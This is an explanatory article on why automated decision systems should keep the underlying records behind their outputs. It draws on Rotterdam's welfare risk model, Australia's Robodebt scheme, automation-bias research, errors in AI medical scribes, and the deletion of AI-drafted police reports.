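# Preserving human access to underlying data in automated decision systems

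## What underlying data is and how it becomes a decision

Automated decision systems are computer programs that make decisions about people, or score and sort cases so that a person can decide faster. Welfare offices, hospitals, banks and police forces use them. Some use machine learning to derive their rules from past examples, and others follow rules written by hand. Either way, the person in charge tends to work from the program's output. For example, a caseworker reads a risk score where a predecessor would have read a file. Preserving access to underlying data means keeping the records behind that output, and keeping them accessible, so that people can check the output against them.

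Underlying data means the records a system used to produce its result, in the earliest form that anyone kept. A derived result is anything the system makes from those records, such as a score, label, summary, chart or recommendation. One example is the clinical note that an AI scribe writes from a recorded consultation. Another is the risk score that call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, see when someone reports suspected child neglect. A third is an AI agent's closing summary of its own work, which a reader can check against the log of the run.

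The definition refers to the earliest form kept because no record is completely raw. An audio recording starts when someone presses the button, and it leaves out people's faces. A form holds answers only to the questions its designer thought of. Going back to the underlying data gets a person closer to the event, but some of what happened will always be missing.

### From a welfare appointment to a fraud investigation

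Between 2017 and 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a machine learning model, built with the consulting firm Accenture, to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent two years obtaining the code, the model and the data behind it. As a result, outsiders can trace the system from start to finish, which is rare.

The data starts with something ordinary, such as an appointment where a caseworker meets a recipient and records the meeting, along with some judgments about the person. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) gives examples of what went into the city's data, including the person's ability to convince others, whether they play sports, and how many times they have emailed the city. The record leaves out most of the conversation, including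 whatever the recipient said that had no field on the form. People with weak Dutch were less likely to have any comment under headings such as "attitude", and the lack of a comment slightly raised the score for one profile the journalists tested.

Next the city converted its records into 315 model inputs per person. A recipient's district became nine yes-or-no variables. Their language became one of 265 numerical codes, and many people had the code 0, which the city admitted it did not understand. People with that code were overrepresented among the high scores. This conversion mostly loses context. A caseworker who notes signs of low self-esteem may be describing someone who needs help, but in the model the comment counted towards suspicion.

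The model then reduced the 315 inputs to one number between 0 and 1. It consisted of 500 decision trees, each of which sorted a person through up to nine questions (such as "Is your gender female?") to an end point with a value attached. Each tree corrected for the errors of the ones before it, and the program added up the values and scaled the total. The score didn't show the reasons behind it, and two people could get the same score for quite different reasons. It also didn't show how little evidence the model had for people like them, such as a 24-year-old. Age weighed more than any other variable, yet the training data held only 52 people under 27, where a representative set would have had about 880.

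Officials ranked everyone by score and referred people from the top tenth for investigation, about 1,000 a year on average. A ranking does not show how far apart adjacent scores are or how accurate the scores are. According to internal documents, the model performed 50 percent better than random selection. In a random sample, about 21 percent of cases involved some breach of the rules. If the improvement applies to that rate, roughly two in three of the people the model selected had broken no rule.

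Some recipients then had to produce bank statements or proof of address. Investigators visited others at home, where they reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes. In the Dutch government's register of algorithms, the Municipality of Rotterdam stresses that the model never ruled on whether anyone had done something illegal, and that an employee always did the research for that finding. So somebody did go back to the records, but only after the score had determined who would be investigated. The investigation was itself a serious consequence for the recipient.

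The city labelled each person it investigated "yes fraud" or "no fraud", giving honest mistakes and deliberate cheating the same label. Each year, it trained a new model on the results of recent investigations. The city put the system on hold in 2021 and has not used it since the beginning of 2022.

### Four stages of automation

How much of such a chain a machine handles varies a great deal from system to system. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave the standard way of describing this. They divided the work into four stages, each of which a designer can automate to a greater or lesser extent:

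1. Information acquisition: gathering the data, as a sensor or an online form does.
2. Information analysis: working out what the data means. Rotterdam's risk score belongs here.
3. Decision selection: choosing among possible actions, as when a cut-off in a ranking determines whom to investigate.
4. Action: carrying the choice out. In Rotterdam this stayed with people.

The scheme is useful because "a human makes the final decision" can describe very different systems. An official who receives organised records and one who receives a finished recommendation both make the final decision, but the second can do so without opening a record.

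### What access takes

Access to data requires more than a file stored on a server. The record must exist, and the person who needs it must have permission to open it, be able to find the part relevant to the case, and understand what it contains. They also need time to read it and the authority to act on what they find. If any of these is missing, the others are of little use.

Journalists asked welfare recipients in Rotterdam to request their own data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023) recounts what they received about their scores and the variables that went into them. One man's mental health struggles had become a variable that contributed to his score. He could now see that variable, but to dispute it he would want whatever the caseworker originally wrote, from which the variable was derived.

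Officials can also fail to understand these systems. When an independent committee heard the journalists' appeal for the model file, its chairwoman asked whether the city could send it to her as a PDF. A model file is a program for calculating scores, so it can't be read like a letter.

Organisations probably find time and authority the easiest conditions to neglect, since a system can lack both and still nominally have a human supervisor. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes how Poland's employment service used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Client advisors could override the category, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged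 or forbade overrides for fear of scrutiny from above.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, went wrong in a related way. It compared tax office income data with the income welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but management set volume targets, and many employees let notices through without a proper review. The EDPS treats this as a failure of "fitting intentions", one of four conditions for effective oversight that it takes from research by Sterz and colleagues. The other three are a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, and the agency to override. Intentions matter because even a reviewer with easy access to the file has a reason not to open it if their employer counts cleared cases.

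### Data and explanations

An explanation of a model shows how the inputs led to the output, including which factors raised a score and by how much. But a person checking whether the inputs were true and the output was right needs access to the data itself. For example, if a file contains the wrong address, even a faultless explanation will cite that address.

Ceelie, a Rotterdam welfare recipient, got about as full an explanation of her risk score as anyone could ask for. In a WIRED article that the AI Incident Database carries, she enters her details one at a time and watches the score change. It starts at 0.3483, rises to 0.4174 because she has no plan for finding work, and falls to 0.3891 because she has lived in the same home for twenty years. Switching the gender from male to female raises it to 0.5123. Her divorce and her adult son, who does not live with her, raise it further, and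 she finishes at 0.643, which counts as high risk. She now knows what drives the score, but someone would have to look at bank statements to find out whether she ever misreported her income.

The journalists had the same problem. They had the working model and could show that it flagged women 1.25 times as often as men when everything else about them was equal, but the city withheld the outcomes of its investigations, so they could not check whether the model was wrong about women more often.

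Amsterdam's welfare fraud model is a cleaner test because it was designed to be explainable. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model used just 15 characteristics of each application, let people see how it arrived at a score, and sent any application scoring above 0.56 to an investigator. Before relying on it, the city had staff re-investigate the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. They found that the model had wrongly selected people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones. The city adjusted the weights in the training data, and the gap nearly closed. But in a live pilot in the summer of 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 percent more often than men. The city shelved it that November.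 People found these errors by re-examining the applications, not by studying how the model worked.

Explanations are still useful. Someone faced with 315 variables needs to know which ones mattered before they can tell which part of the file to check. Some faults are also in the model itself. Running the model on altered data reveals a penalty for weak Dutch that no single case file would show. The danger is that people will rely on the explanation instead of checking the data. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments with access to machine learning recommendations. When a recommendation was wrong and came with a simple explanation, the clinicians chose significantly less accurately.

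### Automation bias and overreliance

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output without looking for evidence against it or giving that evidence due weight. Overreliance is accepting the output when it is wrong. A person can have automation bias for years without overrelying on the system if its output happens to be right.

This makes both hard to measure from the outside. For example, Spanish police use a system called VioGén to judge how much danger a victim of domestic violence is in. According to the EDPS, outside auditors found that officers went along with its recommendation 95 percent of the time. Officers would produce that figure whether they carefully checked a very good system or checked nothing, so someone has to reopen the cases to find out which happened.

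In a laboratory the experimenter knows when the system is wrong, and so can count how many people follow it. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reviews two earlier studies in which participants supervised a simulated life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed its faults. Participants could check each diagnosis against other readings. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 21 percent of participants followed it in one study and 75 percent in the other. Those who followed it had generally not checked properly, and only a minority of the participants who checked everything they needed to made the mistake. This suggests that much of the problem is that people don't look at the data, which is fairly good news for access. But in the paper's own experiments, some people made the same error after seeing the contradictory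 readings and discounting them, and others looked at the readings without taking them in.

The evidence is mixed on whether stopping the automation early, so that the machine analyses and a person chooses, avoids these problems. In a 2001 experiment that Manzey and colleagues describe, pilots dealt with in-flight icing using one of two aids. One identified the type of icing, and the other also recommended a response. Wrong information from either aid made pilots do worse than they did with no aid, and the harm was greater with the aid that made recommendations. But when Manzey's team compared three degrees of automation among 56 engineering students, automation bias appeared regardless of the degree.

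*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a psychologist's paper on industrial plants and aircraft, argued that automating routine work leaves operators to watch the machine and take over when it fails, while destroying the skills they need to do so. Manual skill fades without practice, and knowledge of how a process behaves develops only through use, so operators are least prepared for the hardest moments. A person also cannot check a computer's decisions in real time if it works faster and weighs more factors than they can. Bainbridge concluded that if operators must monitor the details, the computer has to decide by methods and at a speed they can follow, even when that is technically less efficient. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with the computer cannot trace back through its decisions to find where the disagreement began.

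## Why a score or summary cannot show its own errors

Two different records can produce the same summary, as with Rotterdam's risk scores. A person who has only the summary cannot tell which record it came from. This matters most when one record would justify a decision and the other would not.

Information theory has a general version of this point, the data-processing inequality:

I(Y;S) ≤ I(Y;X)

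Here Y is the fact someone wants to know, X is the record, and S is a summary that a system computes from X alone. The letter I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is usually measured in bits, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question whose answers were equally likely. In words, a summary holds at most as much information about the fact as the record does, and no further processing of the summary can recover what it lost.

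The two sides are equal only when the record contains no information about Y beyond what S already provides. Whether this is true depends on the question. A person's total annual wages may be all a tax office needs to calculate the year's tax on them, but the total doesn't show whether the person had any income last March.

AI text generators draw on their training as well as the record. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) gives a version of the inequality that allows for this, which in the notation above is I(Y;S) ≤ I(Y;X,B), where B is background knowledge. Background knowledge can help a model correct a misheard drug name, for example. But it does not include what a particular patient and doctor agreed at an appointment, so if the record leaves that out, anything the model fills in is a guess.

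The inequality ignores how hard the information is to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) illustrates this with encrypted messages, which contain an opponent's plans but are useless until someone decrypts them. For a reader with limited time or computing power, processing can increase the amount of usable information. This is a good reason to use summaries, since a busy caseworker may well learn more from one page than from a file of four hundred. But *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that such processing makes existing information easier to use without adding any. Anyone checking a summary therefore still needs the original record.

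Running the system again is no substitute for checking the underlying data. A consistent system will repeat its mistake, and an updated one may give a different answer that doesn't explain the original. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) reports both problems in experiments on credit decisions. A routine model update changed one applicant's score by only 0.0092, enough to cross the decision threshold, so an auditor with only the updated model could not reproduce the earlier denial. In another experiment, on real credit applications, a system gave perfectly reproducible answers after it had lost the ability to tell applicants apart.

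### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme raised hundreds of thousands of false or unproven debts because of this problem. By law, a person's benefits depended on what they actually earned each fortnight, but the tax office had only the totals that employers reported. The Department of Human Services divided each total evenly over the fortnights in the employment period, which was often the whole financial year. It then compared this average with the earnings the person had reported.

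Suppose a student earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then stops work, claims benefits for the other 13 and truthfully reports no income. Averaging over the year gives $1,000 a fortnight, so every report of zero looks false. A cashier who earns $1,000 every fortnight, claims benefits for the same half of the year and falsely reports no income has the same average, so the average can't show which of them reported falsely.

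| | Student | Cashier |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight, first half of year | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Earnings per fortnight, second half of year | $0 | $1,000 |
| Income reported per fortnight while on benefits | $0 | $0 |
| Annual total from the tax office | $26,000 | $26,000 |
| Average per fortnight | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Apparent under-reporting per fortnight | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Actual under-reporting per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |

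The annual totals, averages and reports are identical for an honest person and one who misreported, so even a better algorithm could not have used the department's figures to tell them apart. If half the people with these figures were honest, payslips would supply the one bit of information needed to determine whether a given person had misreported.

The student's case was not rare. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness to the later public inquiry, explained on Austaxpolicy, a tax policy site, that people without standard full-time jobs are unlikely to have stable earnings, especially students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. Averaging loses no information only when income is consistent. In September 2019 the government's Solicitor-General advised that averaged figures could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a consistent income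 over the period.

That inquiry, a Royal Commission, reported in July 2023. Its overview, which *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints at length, describes how the work of checking moved from the department to the public. Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year in which tax and benefit figures disagreed. They looked through each file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not resolve the discrepancy, required the employer to supply more detailed pay information. Under Robodebt, the department planned to act on 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, and soon after the full rollout in September 2016 it was sending 20,000 notices a week.

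Recipients now had to find the payslips themselves, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and others were unhelpful. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the inquiry heard evidence that Centrelink, which handled the benefits, refused to review debts unless people supplied payslips or bank statements.

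Many people probably never saw the notice, because the department wrote to whatever address it had on file. In pilots in 2015, only about 40 percent of people contacted the department. Others logged in and confirmed the annual total, which was correct, without being warned that the department would average it and bill them. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those who had been through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

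In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a new settlement with $475 million in compensation. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the judge, Beach (2026), wrote that the government had unlawfully asserted at least $1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people. It had collected about $751 million from some 381,000 of them.

### Wrong inputs and lost detail

Robodebt's figures had other faults besides averaging, and checking the source helps with some errors more than others. Errors can be separated into four kinds: wrong inputs, detail lost in aggregation, content that a text generator invents or leaves out, and measures that track the wrong thing.

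Robodebt's inputs were wrong when it failed to match employers' names correctly and counted the same earnings twice. A payslip or an employer's letter would usually show the error, and the department sometimes had one on file. But a Centrelink worker whose complaint reached the minister in January 2017 said the rules stopped officers from checking the system's results against evidence that people or their employers had already provided. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces the inquiry's account of the complaint.

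Checking the source helps less when the source is wrong. Employers could tell the tax office that someone had been employed for the whole financial year, even if that person had worked only part of it. An official who checked the tax record would find the same wrong period. To find the error, the official would need a separate record, such as a payslip, or a conversation with the person.

Aggregation can produce a false result even when every input is correct, as it did for the student. A record with the missing detail will expose the error, provided that someone has kept the record and the person checking can get it. The department raised debts without first collecting fortnightly pay records, so its own staff often had no detailed records to check.

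People can also learn something from a system's rules. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. An expert who read the averaging rule could have predicted that it would produce false debts, but would have needed the payslips to tell which debts were false.

### What text generators invent and leave out

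Averaging discards the same kind of detail in every case, so people can learn what to expect. A text generator makes a new selection of details each time, and it can also add things nobody said.

*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government*, published by the province's auditor general in May 2026, reports that all 20 AI scribes the province had approved for health care providers to buy made errors of some kind when tested. Supply Ontario, the provincial procurement agency, had given all the vendors the same two simulated recordings of conversations between clinicians and patients. Medical professionals then judged whether the notes the vendors sent back were accurate and complete.

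Nine systems fabricated content, including referrals for therapy and orders for blood tests that nobody in the recordings had mentioned. Some notes said "no masses found" when nobody had discussed masses. Twelve systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about a patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six missed them in both. Accuracy counted for only 20 of the 530 points used to approve vendors, with no minimum score, while a presence in Ontario counted for 159.

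Will Falk, a consultant who has written about AI in Canadian health care, objected to the findings in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026). He argued that they concerned scribes from 2024 and the way the province had bought them, and were no evidence about current use. He is right that the tools have changed, and two recordings could not give an error rate for ordinary visits. But the test may also have made the scribes look better than they were, because the vendors ran them offline and could have processed each recording several times before choosing a note. The vendors signed statements that they had not edited the results.

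The evaluators could recognise a wrong drug because they knew what was in the recording. Falk's other argument was that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes, but a clinician whose system has deleted the recording has to do this from memory. The auditor general, Shelley Spence, said that when her own doctor used a scribe, she asked the doctor to look at the transcript afterwards.

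Jinoos Yazdany, a rheumatologist at the University of California, San Francisco, presented an example of a serious error at a National Academies workshop in April 2026, in slides published together with Lee's *AI in Clinical Practice*. Her patient was having serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, and they clearly decided to stop it. The AI scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus." A correct note for a patient doing well on the drug would contain the same words, so another doctor would have no reason to question them. Yazdany knew the note was wrong because she was there, but anyone else would need the recording or transcript of the visit to find the error.

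Some errors are obvious from the text alone. Another slide from the workshop reproduces an AI-written note in which a patient reports no pain when lifting her leg to get on and off a motorcycle, a surfboard, a cruise ship and a maglev train, among dozens of other things. A reader can reject this without a recording because they know roughly what patients talk about. Errors that fit what a reader already expects are more worrying, because the reader has no such reason to doubt them.

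Omissions are harder to catch than invented details, even with the source at hand. A reader who doubts a sentence can look for the passage behind it, but may have to go through the whole source to find what was left out. Yazdany warned that AI-written notes often lose the reasoning behind a decision, such as why a doctor chose a particular test. If the doctor never said the reason aloud, it won't be in the recording either.

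An omission can change a decision even if everything left in the summary is true. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, measured this with 300 excerpts from large US companies' quarterly filings. They had an AI model compress each excerpt to about 4 percent of its length. Two other models read both versions and judged from each whether the company's outlook was good, bad or neutral. The verdict changed between the original and the summary in 31.5 percent of cases, compared with 7.0 percent when the models read the original twice.

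The summaries tended to keep the headline results and drop the caveats and comparisons that put them in context. Such contextual facts made up 25 percent of the facts in the originals but only 9 percent in the summaries. Putting the missing context back restored the original verdict in 37 percent of the cases where it had changed, while adding the same number of random or boilerplate facts did so in 16 to 19 percent. This is fairly good evidence that the missing caveats mattered, although the readers were AI models and human analysts might react differently.

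Better summarising also reduced the share of changed verdicts. An instruction to preserve context cut it to 21.2 percent. Lee and colleagues cut it to 19.5 percent with an AI agent that compared summaries from two models and checked any disagreements against the original. This was their best method, and it relied on going back to the source, but the rate was still well above that for simple rereading.

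Errors can also pass from one summary to the next. At the National Academies workshop, the emergency physician John Lee warned that when a scribe omits a symptom and the doctor signs the note, the omission enters every system that uses the note. The next AI summary then presents the incomplete history as confirmed. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), researchers had AI models pass information along a chain 100 times. The place, the organisation and the central figures tended to survive, while hedges, quotations and qualifying language quickly disappeared. When the researchers then asked the model to present the result to a human reader, it recovered almost nothing, and the average number of surviving elements rose only from 8.7 to 8.8.

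### Measures that track the wrong thing

A result can also mislead because it doesn't measure what people think it measures, even when the inputs are true, the arithmetic is correct and nothing is missing. The officials running Robodebt judged its success by how many reviews they completed and how much money they saved. An auditor could have confirmed every review and every dollar from the files without learning whether the recipients had owed anything. High benchmark scores for AI models can mislead in a similar way.

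The "yes fraud" label in the training data for Rotterdam's model also covered honest mistakes, so even a model that predicted the label perfectly would not have distinguished fraud from them. Checking the labels against the city's records would only have confirmed that staff had entered them correctly.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the Australian government, examined Robodebt's business rules in 2017 and concluded that the scheme raised accurate debts based on the available information. This was reasonable in the narrow sense that the system followed its rules, but those rules used average income when the law required actual income. Government lawyers had advised of this conflict in 2014. Officials eventually gave the Ombudsman that advice, along with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford*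 (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and classed this as corrupt conduct.

Exposing an error like this may take evidence from outside the system, and Robodebt's errors could be checked against plenty of it. When Masterton, a recipient, took the government to court in 2019, the department recalculated the debt from other evidence and arrived at zero. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where people could challenge their debts, had already ruled in a number of cases that averaging alone could not prove what someone had earned. The department corrected those debts when the tribunal told it to, but kept using averaging for others. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so other recipients had little chance of learning that they could win.

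## Keeping the original record complete and unaltered

The Australian government could recalculate Masterton's debt, and arrive at zero, because evidence of her earnings still existed. Many automated systems keep no such evidence. The software deletes its input after producing a result, or someone updates the database and overwrites the old values. Anyone who later doubts the result has nothing to compare it with.

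### What to store

If a patient finds the wrong drug in a medical note, or a welfare recipient disputes a score, a full check needs five things:

1. The original input, such as a recording, a form or a case file, exactly as the system received it.
2. The version of the model and its instructions. Rotterdam trained a new model each year, so an auditor would need the 2019 model to reproduce a score from 2019. For a text generator, the instructions include any prompt the vendor wrote, which the vendor may change without telling its customers.
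3. Intermediate products, such as the transcript that comes between a recording and a note.
4. The output as the system first produced it.
5. The edits people made afterwards, with their names and the dates.

The input matters most, because without it nobody can tell whether the result is right. The other four help show where an error came from. Suppose a signed note gives the wrong dose. If the recording has the right dose and the transcript has the wrong one, the speech recognition software introduced the error. If the transcript is right and the draft is wrong, the text generator did, and if the draft is right, the clinician did. A hospital would respond differently to each, for example by complaining to the vendor about a software error or giving its doctors more time if the error was theirs.

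Lawyers tend to see the items on the same list as liabilities. Foley & Lardner's *AI Transcription Tools in Health Care* (2026), a law firm's guide for hospital counsel, warns that a single AI transcription workflow produces several kinds of records, including audio, transcripts, summaries, draft notes and system logs, each with its own privacy, retention and disclosure risks.

### Databases that overwrite old values

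An ordinary database holds only current information. When someone moves house, a clerk replaces the old address with the new one. This works well for sending mail, but if a decision used the old address, a reviewer can no longer check the decision against it.

Suppose a welfare recipient in Rotterdam moves from Delfshaven to Noord on 1 March, but the city doesn't learn of the move until 10 June. The city's model, which takes district as an input, scores her on 1 May using Delfshaven. If a clerk later overwrites the district, an auditor who opens the file in July will find "Noord" and run the model with it. That may produce a different score from the one in May, and the auditor can't tell whether the model malfunctioned, someone altered the score or the file changed.

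Append-only storage avoids this because the software never changes or removes an entry. A correction goes in as a new line, with the date from which it was true and the date on which the city recorded it:

| District | True from | Recorded on |
|---|---|---|
| Delfshaven | 1 January | 3 January |
| Noord | 1 March | 10 June |

The auditor needs both dates. On 1 May the model had "Delfshaven", so the auditor uses that value to reproduce the score. The auditor can also see that the recipient was living in Noord by then, so the score was based on a wrong input.

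A simpler alternative is a dated snapshot, where the organisation copies the whole database on the day the model runs. Snapshots are easy to add to an existing system and capture exactly what the model had to work with, but they take up a lot of space and miss any value that changed and changed back between two copies. They are probably good enough for a model that scores everyone once a year, but a system that makes decisions all day needs something closer to the append-only table.

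### From a recorded visit to a signed note

AI scribes create an unusually good record of a medical visit, and most hospitals then delete it. A microphone, often on a smartphone, picks up the conversation, and speech recognition turns the audio into a word-for-word transcript. A language model drafts a note from the transcript, and the clinician edits and signs it. Other doctors then rely on the signed note as the account of the visit.

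Most of the detail in the transcript of a medical visit is lost when an AI scribe drafts the note. *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?*, a December 2025 article by Goodman and Morgan in the New England Journal of Medicine, illustrates this with an invented visit, as summarized in IPCSG's *AI Medical Scribes*, a post on a blog for prostate cancer patients. A patient has back pain that is "like fire across the side". It hurts to touch, ibuprofen has not helped, and moving does not make it worse. The draft note reduces this to "musculoskeletal back pain" and a plan for physical therapy. The missing details could point to shingles without a rash, but a doctor who reads only the note has little reason to consider it.

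How long each record lasts varies by hospital and vendor:

| Record | What it contains | How long it usually lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | Everything the microphone picked up | From no time at all to about three months |
| Visit transcript | The words, without the tone of voice | Until the clinician signs, or for some weeks afterwards |
| Draft note | The details the AI selected | Unclear once the clinician has edited it |
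| Signed note | The version the clinician approved | As long as state law requires for medical records |

In one large deployment, an AI scribe transcribed patient visits as they happened and kept no recordings, according to an abstract by Tierney and colleagues (2024), which Ethical Psychology (2025) reproduces. UCLA Health keeps scribe files for 14 days, and Microsoft stores those from Dragon Copilot, a popular scribe, for up to 90 days, according to Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?*. Majid Afshar, a doctor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, told the paper that the draft note stays in the patient's record together with the doctor's edits. But the article also says that raw AI notes should not stay on file long term, so a later reader may not be able to separate the AI's words from the doctor's.

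Goodman and Morgan believe that most US institutions, and perhaps all of them, delete transcripts once the note is final. They base this on conversations with colleagues and discussions in research and legal networks, because hospitals have not made their policies public. This is weak evidence that all institutions do so, but the retention periods at UCLA and Microsoft are consistent with deletion being common.

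### The argument over deleting transcripts

Privacy is the most sympathetic reason to delete. A recording captures everything people say in the room, including remarks that don't belong in a medical file, such as one about a relative's drinking. Goodwin's *AI Transcription Tools Under Scrutiny* (2026), another law firm's guide, notes that transcripts turn talk into durable, searchable records, often on the vendor's computers, and that some licence terms let vendors keep the data indefinitely or train models on it. Deleting a file also prevents anyone from stealing it later. Healthie, which sells software to private practices, presents it as the responsible standard to delete the transcript as soon as the note exists.

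Hospitals seem to worry more about being sued. In a US malpractice case, the patient's lawyers can require the hospital to hand over relevant documents, and a transcript might show a doctor dismissing a symptom that later proved important. Goodman and Morgan say hospitals keep transcripts long enough for clinicians to edit the note, then destroy them before a lawyer would typically file a claim. James Flynn, of the law firm Epstein Becker Green, similarly warns that keeping too much creates legal risk. He would ask whether an AI output materially informed or documented a clinical decision. He thinks prompts and confidence scores might be useful for an audit without belonging beside the clinician's note. A transcript in which doctor and patient agree to stop a drug seems a much stronger candidate for the record.

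Keeping transcripts also creates work for hospitals, which may have to let patients see and amend them. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, gives patients these rights over a defined set of their records, and the law firm Thompson Coburn advises hospitals to decide whether recordings and draft transcripts belong to that set.

The clinician was in the room and can correct the draft if they review it the same day, while they still remember the conversation. But their memory doesn't help the next doctor, as Yazdany's tacrolimus note showed.

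Goodman and Morgan argue for keeping transcripts mainly because nobody can measure how accurate scribes are without them. When they wrote, the field lacked peer-reviewed studies from real visits on how often AI notes contain errors and whether clinicians catch them. US hospitals can deploy scribes without review by the Food and Drug Administration, so no regulator has tested the tools before doctors start using them. By destroying the transcripts, hospitals are losing the best evidence about a product that few people have independently evaluated.

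Researchers could also use transcripts to study whether doctors who interrupt more make more diagnostic errors, or whether people with rare cancers mention subtle symptoms years before diagnosis. A signed note rarely includes the interruptions or the subtle symptoms.

The privacy argument is weaker if the vendor keeps a copy. Goodman and Morgan observe that some AI companies retain de-identified transcripts and recordings to build future products while the hospitals delete theirs. The patient's words still exist, but the hospital can't use them to correct a note. Patients may find it hard to learn which arrangement applies to them. In Australia, Digital Rights Watch, a campaign group, found that scribe companies' data practices varied widely and were unclear, and that fewer than 7 percent of the medical providers using scribes mentioned them in their privacy policies.

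Liability can also be a reason to keep transcripts. A transcript can show that a doctor warned a patient about a side effect. The law firm McDermott notes that some institutions may want to keep recordings for liability reasons, such as documenting aggressive behaviour by patients. Patients also increasingly record visits on their phones, so a hospital that has deleted its transcript may end up in a dispute where only the patient has a recording.

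The case for keeping transcripts for at least some months seems stronger. Privacy and the risk of a breach matter, but a hospital already has to protect other very sensitive records. The malpractice argument mostly concerns the hospital's interests, and the patient's may be the opposite.

### Keeping part of the record

Fixed retention periods are the most common compromise, and their length matters a great deal. Fourteen days gives a clinician time to finish the note but gives anyone else almost no time to discover an error, since a patient with a chronic illness may not be back for three months. Ninety days would cover some of those follow-up visits, but neither period would help much with a missed diagnosis that takes a year to emerge. Any schedule that a hospital designs around lawsuits has this problem, because patients tend to sue when they discover harm, which is also when doctors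 most need to find out what went wrong.

De-identification removes names and other details so that nobody can link a transcript to a particular patient or clinician. Goodman and Morgan suggest permanently de-identifying transcripts, which would eliminate many of the legal risks and preserve the dialogue for research. If the hospital stored each transcript with a de-identified copy of its draft note, researchers could count the errors, but they could not correct any patient's file because they would not know which patient the transcript came from. Conversations are also difficult to anonymise well, since a rare disease and an unusual job may be enough to identify someone.

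Hospitals could also keep identifiable transcripts solely for improving quality, which may shield the transcripts from legal discovery. Goodman and Morgan think new laws may be necessary for transcripts that researchers can link to patients, which are the riskiest and most useful kind. One option is a malpractice "blackout" period when lawyers could not obtain them. That would remove the hospital's main reason to delete the transcripts, but it would prevent a harmed patient from using what may be the best evidence of what happened. Legislators would have to decide whether better research and safer tools justify that loss.

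### Police reports drafted by AI

Police departments have the opposite problem. They generally keep the source footage from body cameras for a set period, but until recently the leading report-writing tool discarded the AI's draft.

That tool is Draft One, from Axon, which makes body cameras and Tasers. It transcribes the audio from an officer's camera, and a language model turns the transcript into a narrative, with bracketed gaps where the officer should add information. The model does not use the video. The officer edits the draft, signs a statement that they have reviewed it, and then either submits it or pastes it into the department's own records system.

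In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reported from public records and Axon's manuals that Axon's Draft One did not save the first draft or any later version. Once an officer pasted the draft elsewhere and closed the window, the draft disappeared. An Axon product manager had said at a public discussion that this was "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for customers and prosecutors.

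Footage can show that a report is wrong, but without the software's draft nobody can tell whether the officer or the software introduced the error. In EFF's example, a report says that someone "made a threatening gesture". The officer may have seen the gesture and added it, or the software may have inferred it from the audio. Without the draft, an officer who lied could also blame the software.

Deleting drafts also hides the errors that officers catch. In Heber City, Utah, a draft included a claim that an officer had turned into a frog, because the camera had picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) retells the story, which became public because a sergeant told a television station. A department that keeps its drafts could compare them with the final reports and count such corrections.

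In a statement quoted in Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, Axon defended Draft One by saying it followed existing practice, since police have long saved only the final, approved report. EFF replied that an officer using a word processor is revising their own text, whereas an officer using Draft One is changing text that came from a company. EFF has the better argument, because an officer can testify about why they rewrote their own sentence but not about why a model wrote one.

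Axon could retrieve more information about the drafts than its customers could. When the police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled to find their AI-written reports for a journalist, a company representative exported the list from Axon's internal tracking. In June 2025, Axon (2025) also described an analysis that compared Draft One's drafts with officers' final reports and stored the results.

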